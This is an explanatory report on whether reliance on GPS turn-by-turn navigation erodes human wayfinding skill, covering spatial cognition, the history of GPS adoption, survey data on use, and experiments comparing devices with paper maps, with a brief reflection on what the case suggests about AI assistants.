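# Satellite navigation and wayfinding skill: whether people chose to rely on GPS, and what the case suggests about AI

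## What does finding your way involve, and what does satellite navigation take over?

Satellite navigation uses radio signals from satellites to work out a position on the ground and, in its most familiar form, to give directions. People usually call the satellites, dashboard devices and phone apps all GPS, after the American Global Positioning System. Within about two decades, many drivers and walkers went from using it occasionally to using it routinely. Psychologists have since asked whether this habit weakens people's wayfinding skill. Several studies link heavy use to poorer knowledge of places and weaker spatial memory, but the links are small and researchers dispute them. Judging the dispute requires knowing what the skill consists of, because a navigation app replaces some parts of it entirely and barely affects others.

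### The parts of the task

Montello and Sas, in *Human Factors of Wayfinding in Navigation*, define navigation as coordinated, goal-directed movement through the environment, and divide it into locomotion and wayfinding. Locomotion means dealing with one's immediate surroundings, such as by staying on the pavement or steering round a parked van. Wayfinding means knowing where to go and how to get there, and it mostly concerns places the traveller cannot yet see. A person can do either without the other, for example by pacing a room or by planning a holiday and never leaving. GPS directions leave locomotion to the traveller, so this report is concerned only with wayfinding.

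A traveller finding their way has to know where they are, choose a route, follow it and, to make the next trip easier, learn something about the place along the way.

People keep track of where they are partly by recognising landmarks and partly by dead reckoning, which is estimating their position from their speed, heading and the time since the last known point. Dead reckoning takes little effort over short distances, but its errors accumulate until a landmark corrects them. People use a memory or a map of the area to choose a route and to work out shortcuts and detours. Following the route means recognising each junction, turning the right way and noticing mistakes. This is almost automatic on a daily commute. Montello and Sas point out that in a strange town it takes deliberate attention and working memory, and they describe it as closer to reasoning than to perception.

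Learning the place is the least visible part of finding your way, because people do it while doing other things. They gain two kinds of knowledge. Route knowledge is a sequence of points and actions, such as turning right at the pharmacy, and it relates each landmark to the traveller. Survey knowledge relates landmarks to one another. For example, the pharmacy is north of the square, and the bridge is about the same distance farther on. Researchers test the two separately. *GPS use and navigation ability*, a research review by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, describes tests of route knowledge in which people recognise junctions and the turns they made there, and tests of survey knowledge in which they draw a map.

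A cognitive map is a mental representation of where places lie in relation to one another, good enough to allow shortcuts and detours. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed the idea in the 1940s to explain how animals move so flexibly through space. It gained physical support when researchers found place cells in the hippocampus of rats, neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. The word "map" may still overstate what the brain holds. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, concludes from the animal evidence that the brain stores a mosaic of fragments at several scales. Some of them overlap, and not all of them preserve distances accurately. Even a practised navigator is therefore unlikely to have a complete, accurate map in their head.

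Someone's survey knowledge, their understanding of an area's layout, may not show in how they walk a route. *Wayfinding Through Orientation* (Schwering, Krukar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two shoppers who take the same streets and turns to the same shop. One knows only the route. The other also knows the layout of the centre, so she realises that her favourite sandwich place must be nearby and goes there for a snack, although she has never walked there from this street. Timing their walks to the shop would not reveal this difference in knowledge.

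### What a map, a dot and a voice each take over

The common aids differ in how many of the four jobs they leave to the traveller.

| Job | Paper map | Position dot on a digital map | Turn-by-turn guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing where you are | Traveller matches map to surroundings | Device | Device |
| Choosing a route | Traveller, with the layout in view | Traveller, with the layout in view | Device |
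| Following the route | Traveller | Traveller, checking against the dot | Device gives each turn; traveller carries it out |
| Learning the place | Traveller, helped by the map | Traveller, helped by the map | Traveller, but the task no longer requires it |

A paper map stores the layout so that the traveller doesn't have to remember it, but the traveller still has to do everything else, including lining the map up with the street. Montello and Sas report that most people work faster and more accurately when the top of the map matches the direction they face. Otherwise they have to rotate the map, physically or mentally, which leads to mistakes. People did get lost with maps, and Montello and Sas note that even brief disorientation causes anxiety and late arrivals and, among drivers, adds to accidents, congestion and wasted fuel.

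Satellite navigation shows your position as a dot on the map, so you don't have to work it out yourself. Each satellite carries an atomic clock and continually broadcasts the time and its own position in orbit. The signal travels at the speed of light, so the delay before it arrives gives the distance to the satellite, roughly 300 metres for every millionth of a second. If the receiver had a perfect clock, distances to three satellites would be enough to locate a point near the ground. A phone's clock is far from perfect, so the receiver uses a fourth satellite and solves four equations to find its three coordinates and its clock error. This calculation gives only a position, which other software uses to show the map, choose the route and give spoken directions.

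A traveller whose map shows only a dot for their current position still has to work out how to reach their destination. Schwering and colleagues describe people who open a map app, compare the dot with the location of a café a few hundred metres away, and set out without asking for a route. An app for finding a parked car at an airport may give even less help, showing only the car's direction and distance, with no map.

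Turn-by-turn guidance also takes over the choice of route. The software gives an instruction at each junction, and the traveller is left with "executing these instructions", as Schwering and colleagues put it. Most devices also show a map, but on a small screen it shows very little of the surroundings when zoomed in far enough to steer by, and the route becomes too small to use when the map is zoomed out far enough to show the town. Many apps also rotate the map as the traveller turns. This saves the traveller from having to align it with the surroundings, though Montello and Sas raise the possibility that a map with a fixed orientation does more to help people learn a layout.

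People giving directions usually describe more than turns. Schwering and colleagues asked 21 young adults to describe three routes through an area they knew, in words and in sketch maps. All of them mentioned landmarks away from the route, such as a city centre that the route only skirted. In the spoken or written descriptions, only 19 per cent of the landmarks marked a turn. The rest were along the way or at a distance, where they could only reassure people or help them work out where they were.

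Schwering and colleagues' evidence that such extras teach people the layout is weaker than their description of what guidance leaves out. In a second experiment, 30 people read one of three sets of written directions for the same 3.9-kilometre route, with the names changed, and then estimated the directions of places along it from memory. Those who read directions generated by Google Maps were off by 77 degrees on average, not much better than the 90 degrees expected from guessing. Those whose directions related the route to the city centre and other landmarks were off by 58 degrees. With so few people, the difference among the groups was not statistically significant, and Schwering and colleagues were at the time designing a rival navigation aid based on the richer directions.

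### Two strategies and the brain systems behind them

People who find their way unaided can remember the same route in different ways. A visitor walking to a railway station might remember that it lies behind the church. This is a spatial memory strategy, because she has stored a relation between two places, and it holds whichever street she arrives by. If she instead remembers "left at the church", she is using a stimulus-response strategy, in which she has stored an action together with the cue for it. This takes almost no thought, but it depends on where she starts. If she approaches the church from the other side, turning left leads her away from the station. Bohbot, McKenzie and colleagues (2012), in *Virtual navigation strategies from childhood to senescence*, describe the stimulus-response strategy as memorising a series of left and right turns from a given starting position.

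Each strategy uses a different part of the brain. Spatial memory depends on the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe that also supports memory for events. Stimulus-response learning depends on the caudate nucleus, a part of the striatum that also handles habits such as riding a bicycle. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, treat the two systems as distinct because damage to either one impairs its own kind of learning and spares the other. Goodroe, Starnes and Brown (2018), in *The Complex Nature of Hippocampal-Striatal Interactions in Spatial Navigation*, describe the classic demonstration, in which Packard and McGaugh found that inactivating the hippocampus blocked rats' learning of places, while inactivating the caudate blocked their learning of responses.

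Human evidence came from *Cognitive Strategies Dependent on the Hippocampus and Caudate Nucleus in Human Navigation* (Iaria, Petrides and colleagues, 2003). Fifty people moved through a computer maze with eight paths leading out from a centre and mountains, trees and a sunset as landmarks. They collected objects from four of the paths and then had to remember to take the other four. At the start, 23 people relied on the relations between landmarks, while 27 counted paths from the starting position or from a single landmark. By the end, only 14 still relied on the relations between landmarks, and nobody had switched from counting. Counting suited this maze, where the starting position never changed, and the people who didn't switch to it took longer and made more errors.

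Iaria and colleagues then scanned the brains of 14 more people during the same task. Seven began with landmarks, and their right hippocampus was more active in the first two of the eight scans. The seven who counted throughout showed no such rise, but had fairly steady activity in the caudate nucleus from the fourth scan onward. The groups were small, and the researchers sorted people by their own accounts of how they did the task. In the larger experiment, sorting people by their errors matched those accounts only 68 to 78 per cent of the time. Still, people drifted from landmarks to habit through repetition alone, without any navigation device.

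Turn-by-turn guidance resembles the stimulus-response strategy because both tie an action to a point on the route. Dahmani and Bohbot draw this comparison, which led them to ask whether years of GPS use weaken spatial memory. But a commuter who turns left at the church has learned to do so, while a driver who hears the instruction every morning doesn't need to learn even that. Guidance might therefore exercise the habit system at the expense of the hippocampus, or it might exercise neither, and the resemblance alone is not enough to determine which.

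The closest brain evidence comes from Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*. They trained 24 people in the streets of Soho, London, and a day later scanned their brains while they watched ten films of journeys through the district. Participants chose the way at each junction in five of the films, and the experimenters told them which button to press in the other five. Activity in the right posterior hippocampus tracked the change in the number of connecting streets each time the film entered a new street, but only when participants were choosing the way. Being told which button to press seems much like following a satnav, but no one in the study used a device, and the lack of a correlation in that condition does not mean that the hippocampus was idle.

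Goodroe and colleagues also warn against separating the two systems too sharply. The hippocampus helps people recall routes, especially overlapping routes that call for different turns at the same corner, and parts of the striatum work with it when a traveller has to change plans. The researchers suggest it may be better to distinguish behaviour that draws on a model of the surroundings from behaviour that runs on habit, whatever mixture of maps and turns a person has in mind. On that view, turn-by-turn guidance matters mainly because it removes the planning.

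### Offloading, deskilling and unchosen delegation

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task, as a shopping list and every aid in the table above do. Gesnot (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought*, a working paper by an independent researcher, applies the term to people who entrust memories, calculations or decisions to algorithms, and closely links it to the weakening of unused faculties. Offloading and its effects on skill are better treated separately, because a walker who reads a paper map every day offloads the layout of the town but also practises orientation.

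Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. Offloading leads to deskilling only if the tool takes over the part that needs practice and the person seldom does that part otherwise. Someone who learned to drive using phone navigation is a slightly different case because they never had the skill to lose, but they may be just as unable to find their way without the phone as a driver who lost the skill.

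Unchosen delegation is handing over a task through many small decisions without ever deciding to hand it over entirely. A driver turns on guidance for a trip to a strange town. She leaves it on for the way home because of the traffic, later uses it for a drive she has made twice before, and eventually has it running on the commute in case of roadworks. Each decision is sensible for that trip, but she never decides to stop finding her own way. Psychologists use the term melioration for choosing whatever is better now without counting the effect on later options.

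The case interests people who study AI because the tool worked. On nearly every trip, the device got travellers where they asked to go, often faster than they would have managed alone. A natural way to judge an AI assistant is also one request and one answer at a time, and a navigation app would pass that test. If its users have ended up with less skill than they would have wanted, the failure shows only across many trips. Finding it takes years of use and some idea of what the same people could otherwise have done. People have used satellite navigation for that long, but conversational AI reached the general public only with ChatGPT, at the end of 2022.

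## How did occasional use become routine use?

A driver will leave guidance running on her commute only if the signal is accurate, the device is cheap and the software provides information about the road that she doesn't already have. None of these conditions held for most people in 1999. Governments and companies created them over roughly the next decade, and the reasons they gave at the time mostly concerned safety, commerce or convenience.

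### A better signal, and phones that report their position

Until 2000 the US government deliberately made the public GPS signal less accurate to protect national security. On 1 May 2000 President Bill Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) announced that this would end at midnight and that civilians would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately. The Secretary of Defense had recommended the change after consulting other departments and the Director of Central Intelligence, and they judged that it would best serve transport safety, science and commerce worldwide. The military gave up little, because it had shown that it could deny the signal to a single region in a crisis. Clinton had committed in 1996 to making the change by 2006, so civilians got it about six years early, and their existing receivers became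 more accurate that night without modification.

GPS had more than 4 million users worldwide at the time, according to the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), a fact sheet from the same day. Officials expected the change to put GPS into more cars. Until then, a navigation unit could locate a car only to within a hundred metres, which made it hard to tell which of several parallel highways the car was on. With a better signal, manufacturers could also drop some of the software that compensated for the error, and charge less. Clinton's 1996 directive had listed wider use among the goals for GPS. Neither the statement nor the fact sheet mentions that drivers might lose a skill.

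Phones became locatable because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, wanted emergency services to be able to find people who called 911 from a mobile phone. When it wrote its rules in 1996, it assumed that the network would work out the caller's position, for example by triangulating the phone's signal. Three years later, phones that could locate themselves had improved so much that the FCC rewrote the rules to allow them, as it explained in *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (1999). Carriers that chose this method had to begin selling such phones by March 2001, a deadline the FCC later extended by seven months. Under the original timetable, at least 95 per cent of the new digital phones they activated had to be locatable by October 2002. The FCC also required these phones to be accurate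 to within 50 metres for 67 per cent of calls, against 100 metres for carriers that relied on the network.

The FCC did not require GPS, and a phone that could report its position to an emergency operator could not yet give its owner directions. But many companies developing GPS for phones took the stricter standard as an endorsement, according to FindLaw's *GPS Update*, a legal commentary on the rules. Carriers now had a regulatory reason to sell phones with GPS receivers, whether or not their customers wanted help with directions.

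### Cheap devices for the car

Companies had been trying to sell car navigation since long before the signal improved. The Dutch manufacturer TomTom recalled in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2007* that entrepreneurs had begun digitising Europe's roads about 25 years earlier, hoping that many new cars would soon have navigation equipment. Buyers found it expensive, inefficient and hard to use. The high price of computer memory held TomTom back until around the turn of the century, when prices fell as people bought digital cameras and music players. The company released GPS navigation for handheld computers in 2002 and its first all-in-one car device in 2004.

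TomTom sold 248,000 of these devices in 2004, 4.7 million in 2006 and 9.6 million in 2007. Its average price fell by 37 per cent in 2007 alone, to €170. The company attributed this mainly to cheaper components, but competition also played a part. Fierce Network's *TomTom and Garmin lose their way*, a BusinessWeek article from April 2008, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Mitac cut its prices sharply in the 2006 holiday season and forced its two larger rivals to follow. An analyst quoted there put the average price of a device at $505 in 2004 and $249 in 2007.

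Estimates of device sales vary widely. The same analyst counted more than 22 million sales in 2007, while the Associated Press reported 33.9 million, almost three times its figure for 2006. Most drivers still had no device in April 2008, when the Associated Press reported that 10 per cent of American drivers and 20 per cent of European drivers owned one. TomTom's chief executive, Harold Goddijn, expected the share to reach half eventually. European sales rose by a further 20 per cent in 2008, to 18.1 million, according to figures from the market researcher GfK in just4business' *Record sales of portable navigation devices* (2009).

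Some drivers got navigation because their employer bought it. TomTom sold businesses a system that gave drivers directions and let managers track vehicles and message their drivers. Subscriptions rose from 14,000 to 34,000 during 2007. Ride-hailing and delivery apps are also well placed to provide directions, since the app that offers a driver a job already has the address. Companies may therefore partly decide whether people who drive for a living use guidance, and surveys of the general public do not separate these drivers from everyone else.

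### Free guidance on the phone

In 2008 companies disagreed about whether phones would replace car navigation devices. TomTom's chief operating officer told the Associated Press that phones had small screens and navigation drained their batteries. Nokia, then the largest phone maker, planned to build navigation into about half of its models within two to four years, according to an analyst in the BusinessWeek article.

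On 28 October 2009, Google added free spoken turn-by-turn guidance to its maps on phones that ran Android 2.0. The Google engineer Iljya Kalai wrote in *Google Maps Navigation comes to Android 2.0* (2009) that the company's directions had until then come as a written list, which was "not particularly useful while you're actually driving". Google (2009) added on its official blog the same day that a list doesn't tell drivers when their turn is coming up or help them if they miss it. The new software recalculated the route automatically after a missed turn, which had been one of the occasions when even drivers with printed directions had to work out where they were.

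On launch day, Clint Boulton (2009) suggested in *Google Launches Free GPS for Android 2.0 Smartphones* that Android owners might soon take their Garmin devices out of the car. By June 2010, Google had extended its free navigation service to Canada and ten European countries (Google, 2010). Phones later displaced many dedicated devices. In an undated survey by the Center for the Digital Future, *What type of GPS navigation do you use in your car?*, 51 per cent of people who thought GPS navigation important for cars used their phone for it, and 20 per cent used a dedicated device. Another 16 per cent had a system built into the car, and 11 per cent used none.

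Price affected how people used GPS as well as how many used it. Someone who paid $500 for a device in 2004 probably had a particular need for it, such as frequent trips to unfamiliar towns. A phone owner in 2010 already carried a device that could give directions, and using it for one more trip cost nothing.

### From strange cities to the drive to work

Drivers who know the way don't need directions, so companies that wanted people to use navigation every day had to offer something else. In his statement to TomTom's shareholders for 2007, Goddijn said he wanted the device to change from one that stops people getting lost into one that gets them there faster, cheaper and more safely, "even when they do know their destination". In November 2007, TomTom had launched a live traffic service in the Netherlands with the phone company Vodafone.

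Google also began helping drivers avoid traffic. *New ways to beat traffic with Google Maps* (2008), by the Google engineers Brandt and Solyanik, announced in April 2008 a feature that showed typical traffic for any day and time, so that people could plan a drive around likely jams. Live traffic, which Google also dates to 2008, improved once phones began supplying the data. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A., SoCal street traffic now visible on Google Maps* (2009) explains that when people opened the map on their phones, Google collected their locations anonymously and used them to refine its traffic estimates. It could then show conditions on city streets, so that a driver could leave a jammed freeway for a quicker way home. Each additional user improves the estimates, which attracts more users.

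In *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009), Google invited people to contribute data during their "daily drive to work", the most familiar journey many of them make. By August 2012 it was extending live traffic to more than 130 smaller American cities, including Kalamazoo, Michigan (*Know the traffic to speed up your trips in new cities*, 2012).

In April 2012, a third of American smartphone owners had used their phone in the past 30 days to find the fastest way somewhere from live traffic or public transport information, according to Pew Research Center's *Three-quarters of smartphone owners use location-based services*. It is uncertain how many of them already knew the route, because the surveys record how often people consult a phone but seldom why. People can keep using GPS after their original reason for it has gone. For example, an LAist reporter with a keen sense of direction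 moved to Los Angeles in 2019 and planned to give up GPS once she had her bearings, but she was still using it almost six years later.

### How many people used it, and how often

The best early figures for the United States come from Pew Research Center, which surveyed adults by telephone. In *Three-quarters of smartphone owners use location-based services*, Kathryn Zickuhr (2012) reported that 23 per cent of adults in May 2011 and 41 per cent in February 2012 used a phone to get directions or other information related to their location. The question covered more than navigation, so someone who had only looked up reviews of a nearby restaurant could answer yes. Pew also changed the wording slightly between the two surveys.

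Part of the increase reflects the spread of smartphones, which 35 per cent of adults owned in 2011 and 46 per cent in 2012. The share of owners who got location information on their phones also rose, from 55 to 74 per cent. Together, these figures mean that about 19 per cent of all adults got location information on a smartphone in 2011 and 34 per cent in 2012. If only ownership had grown, the second figure would have been about 25 per cent, so more than half of the rise came from a change in how owners used their phones.

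In April 2012, 65 per cent of smartphone owners told Pew they had used their phone for turn-by-turn navigation or directions while driving, and 15 per cent did so on a typical day. Anderson and Smith (2015), in *The smartphone*, reported that 67 per cent used turn-by-turn driving guidance at least occasionally and 31 per cent frequently, while 16 per cent never did. Among owners aged 18 to 29, 80 per cent used it at least occasionally, compared with somewhat more than a third of those aged 65 and over. These are shares of smartphone owners, so the shares of all adults were lower.

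Ten years later, the pollsters YouGov asked 1,181 American adults how often they used turn-by-turn GPS directions, and asked separately about their own community and about areas they didn't know. The answers, from YouGov's *Navigation Skills* (2025), were:

| Use of turn-by-turn directions | In their own community | In an area they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 4% | 35% |
| Usually | 10% | 31% |
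| Sometimes | 25% | 18% |
| Rarely | 33% | 8% |
| Never | 26% | 6% |
| Not sure | 2% | 2% |

In unfamiliar areas, two-thirds of Americans always or usually used guidance. Close to home only 14 per cent did, though another 25 per cent sometimes used it. Eighteen per cent of the sample said they never drove, which probably lowers the figures somewhat.

*Drivers ditch road signs for sat navs* (Visavadia, 2026) reported much higher figures for Britain. In a survey of 2,000 adults for the car-finance firm Carmoola, 90 per cent of motorists used satellite navigation for most trips, including short ones. Among those aged 25 to 34, 28 per cent used it on every journey and a further 20 per cent used it even for quick errands or trips they knew well.

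The headline figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of that survey. Only 75 per cent of drivers aged 45 to 54, and the same share of those over 65, said they used satellite navigation or online maps for longer or unfamiliar journeys. If a quarter of these drivers do without them on such journeys, it is unlikely that 90 per cent of all motorists use them for most trips. The figures for young drivers look more plausible, and they suggest that a sizeable minority now navigate by phone almost everywhere. Even that conclusion is weakly supported, because it rests on a commercial survey reported in a news story that doesn't give the wording of the questions.

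### Maps, directions from strangers and remembered routes

GPS overtook paper maps gradually. PLANADVISER's *GPS Takes Drivers Off Course*, an undated report of an American survey, reports that nearly 40 per cent of adults relied mainly on maps, atlases, guidebooks or printed directions for trips to unfamiliar places, while almost a third relied mainly on GPS. About 46 per cent of drivers with cars kept a physical map in the vehicle. Among drivers, 57 per cent of those over 55 depended on paper, compared with 39 per cent of those aged 35 to 44. By 2025 the order had clearly reversed, with two-thirds of YouGov's respondents always or usually using turn-by-turn directions in unfamiliar areas. The two surveys asked different questions, though, so the difference between their results is a poor measure of how many people gave up paper.

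Printed directions were used for a shorter time. In 2008 the Associated Press still expected some drivers to print route maps before they set out, but spoken guidance on phones made this largely unnecessary.

People still read maps on screens. In a 2025 YouGov poll, almost half of respondents looked at a physical or digital map at least once a week, and 59 per cent agreed that they enjoyed reading maps. Travellers using a map on a screen can still choose their own route, as the previous section described. The poll didn't distinguish people who study a map from people who glance at one while a voice directs them.

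The evidence on asking for directions is mostly anecdotal. In 2008, manufacturers joked that their devices saved marriages because couples no longer argued about whether to stop and ask the way. In the British survey, one in four said they would stop and ask if their satellite navigation failed, so for some people asking has become a fallback. Without a similar survey from the 1990s, nobody can say how much rarer asking has become.

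There is also no baseline for remembered routes. In 2025, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that they could usually remember a new route after travelling it once. When finding their way back to a place without directions, 62 per cent said they remember landmarks and 29 per cent said they compare the route with a mental map. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 76 per cent of Americans thought they could definitely or probably navigate with a compass. People may well have been at least as confident in 1995.

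### Does this amount to near-total reliance?

On the American figures, satellite navigation can fairly be called routine in unfamiliar areas, where 84 per cent of people use it at least sometimes, though only 35 per cent always do. In their own communities, 59 per cent rarely or never use it. A minority, apparently younger on average, use it routinely nearly everywhere. These figures are too low to describe even use as near-total, let alone reliance.

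Reliance is different from use. A person relies on guidance to the extent that she would get lost, or wouldn't set out, without it. Someone who runs an app every day to avoid traffic may know the city well, while someone who uses it twice a year may be unable to make those two trips without it. Surveys of use don't measure this difference, and even the questionnaire scale that psychologists call GPS reliance measures how often people use GPS in various situations.

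A few polls come closer to the question by asking how people would manage without GPS. YouGov's *How well would you be able to find your way around* (2022) asked 7,662 American adults about their local area. *Could You Navigate Your Local Area Without GPS?*, a summary by the radio station 107.5 Kool FM of what appears to be the same poll, reports that 42 per cent expected no problem, 35 per cent thought they would do okay and 17 per cent said it would be a challenge. Only 28 per cent of people under 30 were very confident, compared with 54 per cent of seniors. In the 2025 poll, 53 per cent of Americans called themselves good or excellent at navigating without turn-by-turn directions, and 17 per cent called themselves poor or terrible.

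Pew's 2015 survey found a sign of dependence that doesn't rely on people's ratings of their own skill. Getting directions was the problem smartphone owners most often reported having without their phone. Anderson and Smith also found that 52 per cent of people who at least occasionally used phone guidance said they couldn't live without their phone, compared with 34 per cent of those who rarely or never used phone guidance. This second finding is weaker evidence, since people who navigate by phone probably use it more for everything else.

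In the British survey, 57 per cent of drivers aged 55 to 64 would turn to road signs and landmarks if their satellite navigation stopped working, compared with 44 per cent of those aged 25 to 34. Visavadia takes this as evidence that younger drivers are less able to navigate by signs. The difference may only mean that younger drivers would try something else first, such as a passenger's phone.

All of these answers are self-reports, and YouGov cautions in *Can Americans get around without GPS* that its poll did not test ability. Young people may be less confident because they grew up with guidance or because they have had fewer years of driving to learn their area. The people who use guidance most are also the least likely to have checked whether they still need it, because they rarely drive without it.

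## What do people learn of a place when a device guides them?

Surveys that ask people how they would manage without GPS cannot separate the device's effect from people's reasons for using it. Experimenters avoid this problem by taking people to a place they have never seen, choosing who gets a device, and then testing what everyone has learned. These experiments measure how much people learn about one place, usually on a single trip. They do not show whether years of guided trips weaken the ability to learn places. Answering that requires different evidence.

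### Six short walks with a phone

Toru Ishikawa and three colleagues published an experiment in 2008 that led to many others, according to *Navigating in Virtual Environments*. As Jarrett (2008) describes it in *Don’t ditch your paper maps just yet*, 66 people walked to six destinations in a town, over routes of 157 to 325 yards with three turns each. Twenty-two carried a mobile phone with GPS and 23 carried an A4 paper map. The other 21 first followed a researcher along the routes, then had to find the way by themselves.

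The people with GPS walked farther and stopped more often than either other group. Those who had already walked the routes with the researcher arrived fastest and stopped least. Everyone then estimated directions and sketched a map. According to the abstract, quoted by Nova (2008) in *GPS versus maps versus direct experience*, GPS users made larger direction errors than the people the researcher had led, and their maps showed less accurately how the streets connect.

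Jarrett reports that the GPS users also drew worse maps than the paper-map users, but the abstract and Miola and colleagues compare the GPS users' maps only with those of the people who had walked the routes beforehand. Those people had covered each route twice by the time they drew it, and the GPS users only once, so the extra walk may explain part of the gap. They had also followed a guide on the first walk, though a human one, and then had to remember the way.

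Ishikawa's group suggested that people were unfamiliar with the technology, that the screen was often too small to show both their position and their destination, and that the constantly moving map led them to look down instead of around them. The first two reasons apply less to people who have used a smartphone for a decade.

Other experiments do find that people learn less with a device than with a paper map. Nova (2006), in *Navigation Assistance and Spatial Learning*, quotes an experiment by Stefan Münzer and colleagues in which assisted walkers "learned virtually nothing about the spatial configuration of the real environment", while people who used maps remembered the route almost perfectly. In a field experiment described in *GPS and Road Map Navigation*, people explored an unfamiliar neighbourhood with either GPS or a road map. Those with the map understood the layout better and were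 more accurate about where they had seen things.

### Guidance compared with what?

In these experiments, researchers have given the comparison group a paper map with the route drawn on it, a paper map without the route, spoken directions, a different display on the same device, or no aid. Each option leaves the traveller a different part of the work of finding the way, so the experiments test different things.

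Sugimoto, Kusumi and colleagues (2021), in *Online mobile map effect*, compared a phone map with a paper map under unusually similar conditions. Twenty young adults each walked two routes of about a kilometre through a residential part of Kyoto, one with each map. Both maps showed the route. The phone also showed the walker's position, but the researchers did not allow turn-by-turn instructions. After each walk, people had to find their way back to the start without a map, which they had not expected the first time.

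On the outward walk, nobody strayed with the phone and two people strayed with the paper map. On the way back, four of the 20 strayed after using the phone and one after using paper. This pattern only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The phone's map was also drawn at a quarter of the paper map's scale, so its users saw less detail unless they zoomed in. People named fewer landmarks after the phone walk, three on average against four, but they recognised photographs of the route about equally well after both walks.

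People rated their confidence almost identically before the walk back, whichever map they had used. The sample is small, but if the result holds generally, people who learn less with a phone do not notice, so they would have no reason to put the phone away on their next trip.

In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools*, people with a paper map had to plan their own route because the map did not show one. People whose tool displayed the route followed it, and they remembered the scenes they passed less well than the map users did. Together with the Kyoto result, this suggests that scene memory may depend more on whether travellers plan the route than on whether the map is on paper or a screen. This is a conjecture, because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

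Heft, Schwimmer and Edmunds (2021), in *Assessing the Effect of a Visual Navigational System on Route-Learning*, compared two forms of guidance. Twenty-one students drove a simulated car through a large virtual city, on a route with 18 or 19 intersections. Ten followed a yellow line and a GPS display. For the other eleven, the experimenter said "turn left" or "turn right" just before each turn. Ten minutes later everyone drove the same route without help. The students who had used the display chose correctly at 71 per cent of intersections, while those who had listened to the experimenter did so at 84 per cent.

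Neither group chose its own route, so the loss of planning cannot explain that difference. Heft and colleagues think the display drew people's eyes away from the transitions between one view of the city and the next, which they regard as the main information for learning a route. They present the work as a pilot, and the gap is so large relative to the variation between students that a bigger sample would probably shrink it. Spoken guidance may also impair learning. They cite an earlier experiment on desktop computers in which verbal instructions worsened people's memory for landmarks, their sketch maps and their pointing to places out of view.

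Münzer, Zimmer and Baus (2012), in *Navigation assistance*, guided every participant and varied the display. In their first experiment, 84 high-school students toured a university campus they had never visited. Some saw directions in an eye-level view, and others saw the same directions in a view that showed more of the layout. The eye-level view kept students on the route better, but the other group learned more of the layout, as measured by direction estimates and sketch maps. A second experiment, with 48 students, compared a map that kept north at the top with one that turned as the walker turned, and both kept people on the route. Poor learning is therefore partly a result of what the designer puts on the screen.

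The students' capacity to hold visual and spatial information in mind also explained a considerable part of the differences in how well they followed the route and how much they learned. In Kyoto, too, people with a better sense of direction retraced the routes more accurately, whichever map they had used. Sugimoto and colleagues expected the phone to hinder people with a poor sense of direction more, but found no sign of this. Most people walked back without a mistake, though, so such a difference would have been hard to detect.

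An aid can help people learn a place. In *Impact of Learning Methods on Spatial Knowledge Acquisition*, people who explored an area on foot with a two-dimensional map did better at recognising scenes, judging directions and reconstructing the layout than people who explored it without one. A guided traveller who learns less than a map reader may therefore still learn as much as someone who explored without any aid. Few experiments include all three groups, so it is difficult to tell whether guidance reduces learning or a good map improves it.

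### Two better, two worse, two the same

Miola and colleagues searched the literature in December 2022 and found six experiments that gave some people GPS and then tested their knowledge of the place. The GPS users knew less in two experiments (Ishikawa and colleagues, 2008; Münzer and colleagues, 2012) and did better on at least one test in two others (Johansson and colleagues, 2013; Sönmez and Önder, 2019). The remaining two found no difference (Fajnerová and colleagues, 2018; Ishikawa, 2019). Differences in the comparison groups and the tests partly explain the mixed results.

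| Experiment | What the comparison group had | Result for the GPS group | Risk of bias, as rated by Miola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishikawa and colleagues, 2008 | A paper map, or a walk along the route beforehand | Worse directions and sketch maps than people who had walked the route | Moderate |
| Münzer and colleagues, 2012 | Displays that showed more of the layout | Worse knowledge of the layout | Moderate |
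| Johansson and colleagues, 2013 | No aid | Better direction estimates | Moderate |
| Sönmez and Önder, 2019 | Directions from other people | More paths in sketch maps, no difference in landmarks | High |
| Fajnerová and colleagues, 2018 | No aid | No difference in direction estimates | High |
| Ishikawa, 2019 | A paper map | No difference in direction estimates | Moderate |

The two favourable results are weaker than they look. Johansson's participants could use the GPS during the test, so their better estimates may show only that a device helps people to point. Sönmez and Önder's GPS users drew more paths than people who had asked others for directions, but they did not include more landmarks or junctions. They may have drawn more paths because the map on the screen showed them some streets off the route, which people who only hear directions do not see.

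The remaining studies do not all support critics of GPS either. Münzer's comparison groups also followed a device, so the experiment is evidence about displays, not about guidance itself. Fajnerová's participants wore glasses that overlaid GPS directions on the real world for about three hours a week over three months. That tests whether prolonged use changes a person's abilities, not what they learn on one guided trip. Miola and colleagues also rated the experiment among the weakest of the six.

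Ishikawa's 2019 experiment is the hardest to reconcile with the view that guidance clearly harms learning. The same people used GPS and a paper map, and they estimated directions equally well after using each. With GPS, they travelled farther, took longer, and stopped and left the route more often. Unfamiliar technology is a less convincing explanation for this poorer performance in 2019 than it was in 2008. In most of the other experiments that Miola and colleagues reviewed, people found their way better while the GPS was on.

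The quality of the experiments limits what any count of their results can show. Miola and colleagues reviewed eleven experiments, including those that tested only wayfinding. None reported whether participants or experimenters knew who was in which condition, only seven reported assigning people at random, and only one reported how reliable its measures were. Some of this is unavoidable, since walkers know whether they are holding a phone, and the reviewers' checklist was designed for health care. But experimenters can score sketch maps without knowing who drew them.

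In the Kyoto and virtual-driving experiments, which are not among the six, people remembered routes less well after using a device. On balance, people who follow a device probably learn less about a place than people who plan a route on a paper map. The evidence is much less clear when the paper map already shows the route, and there is too little evidence to say how large the loss is.

### Planning and attention

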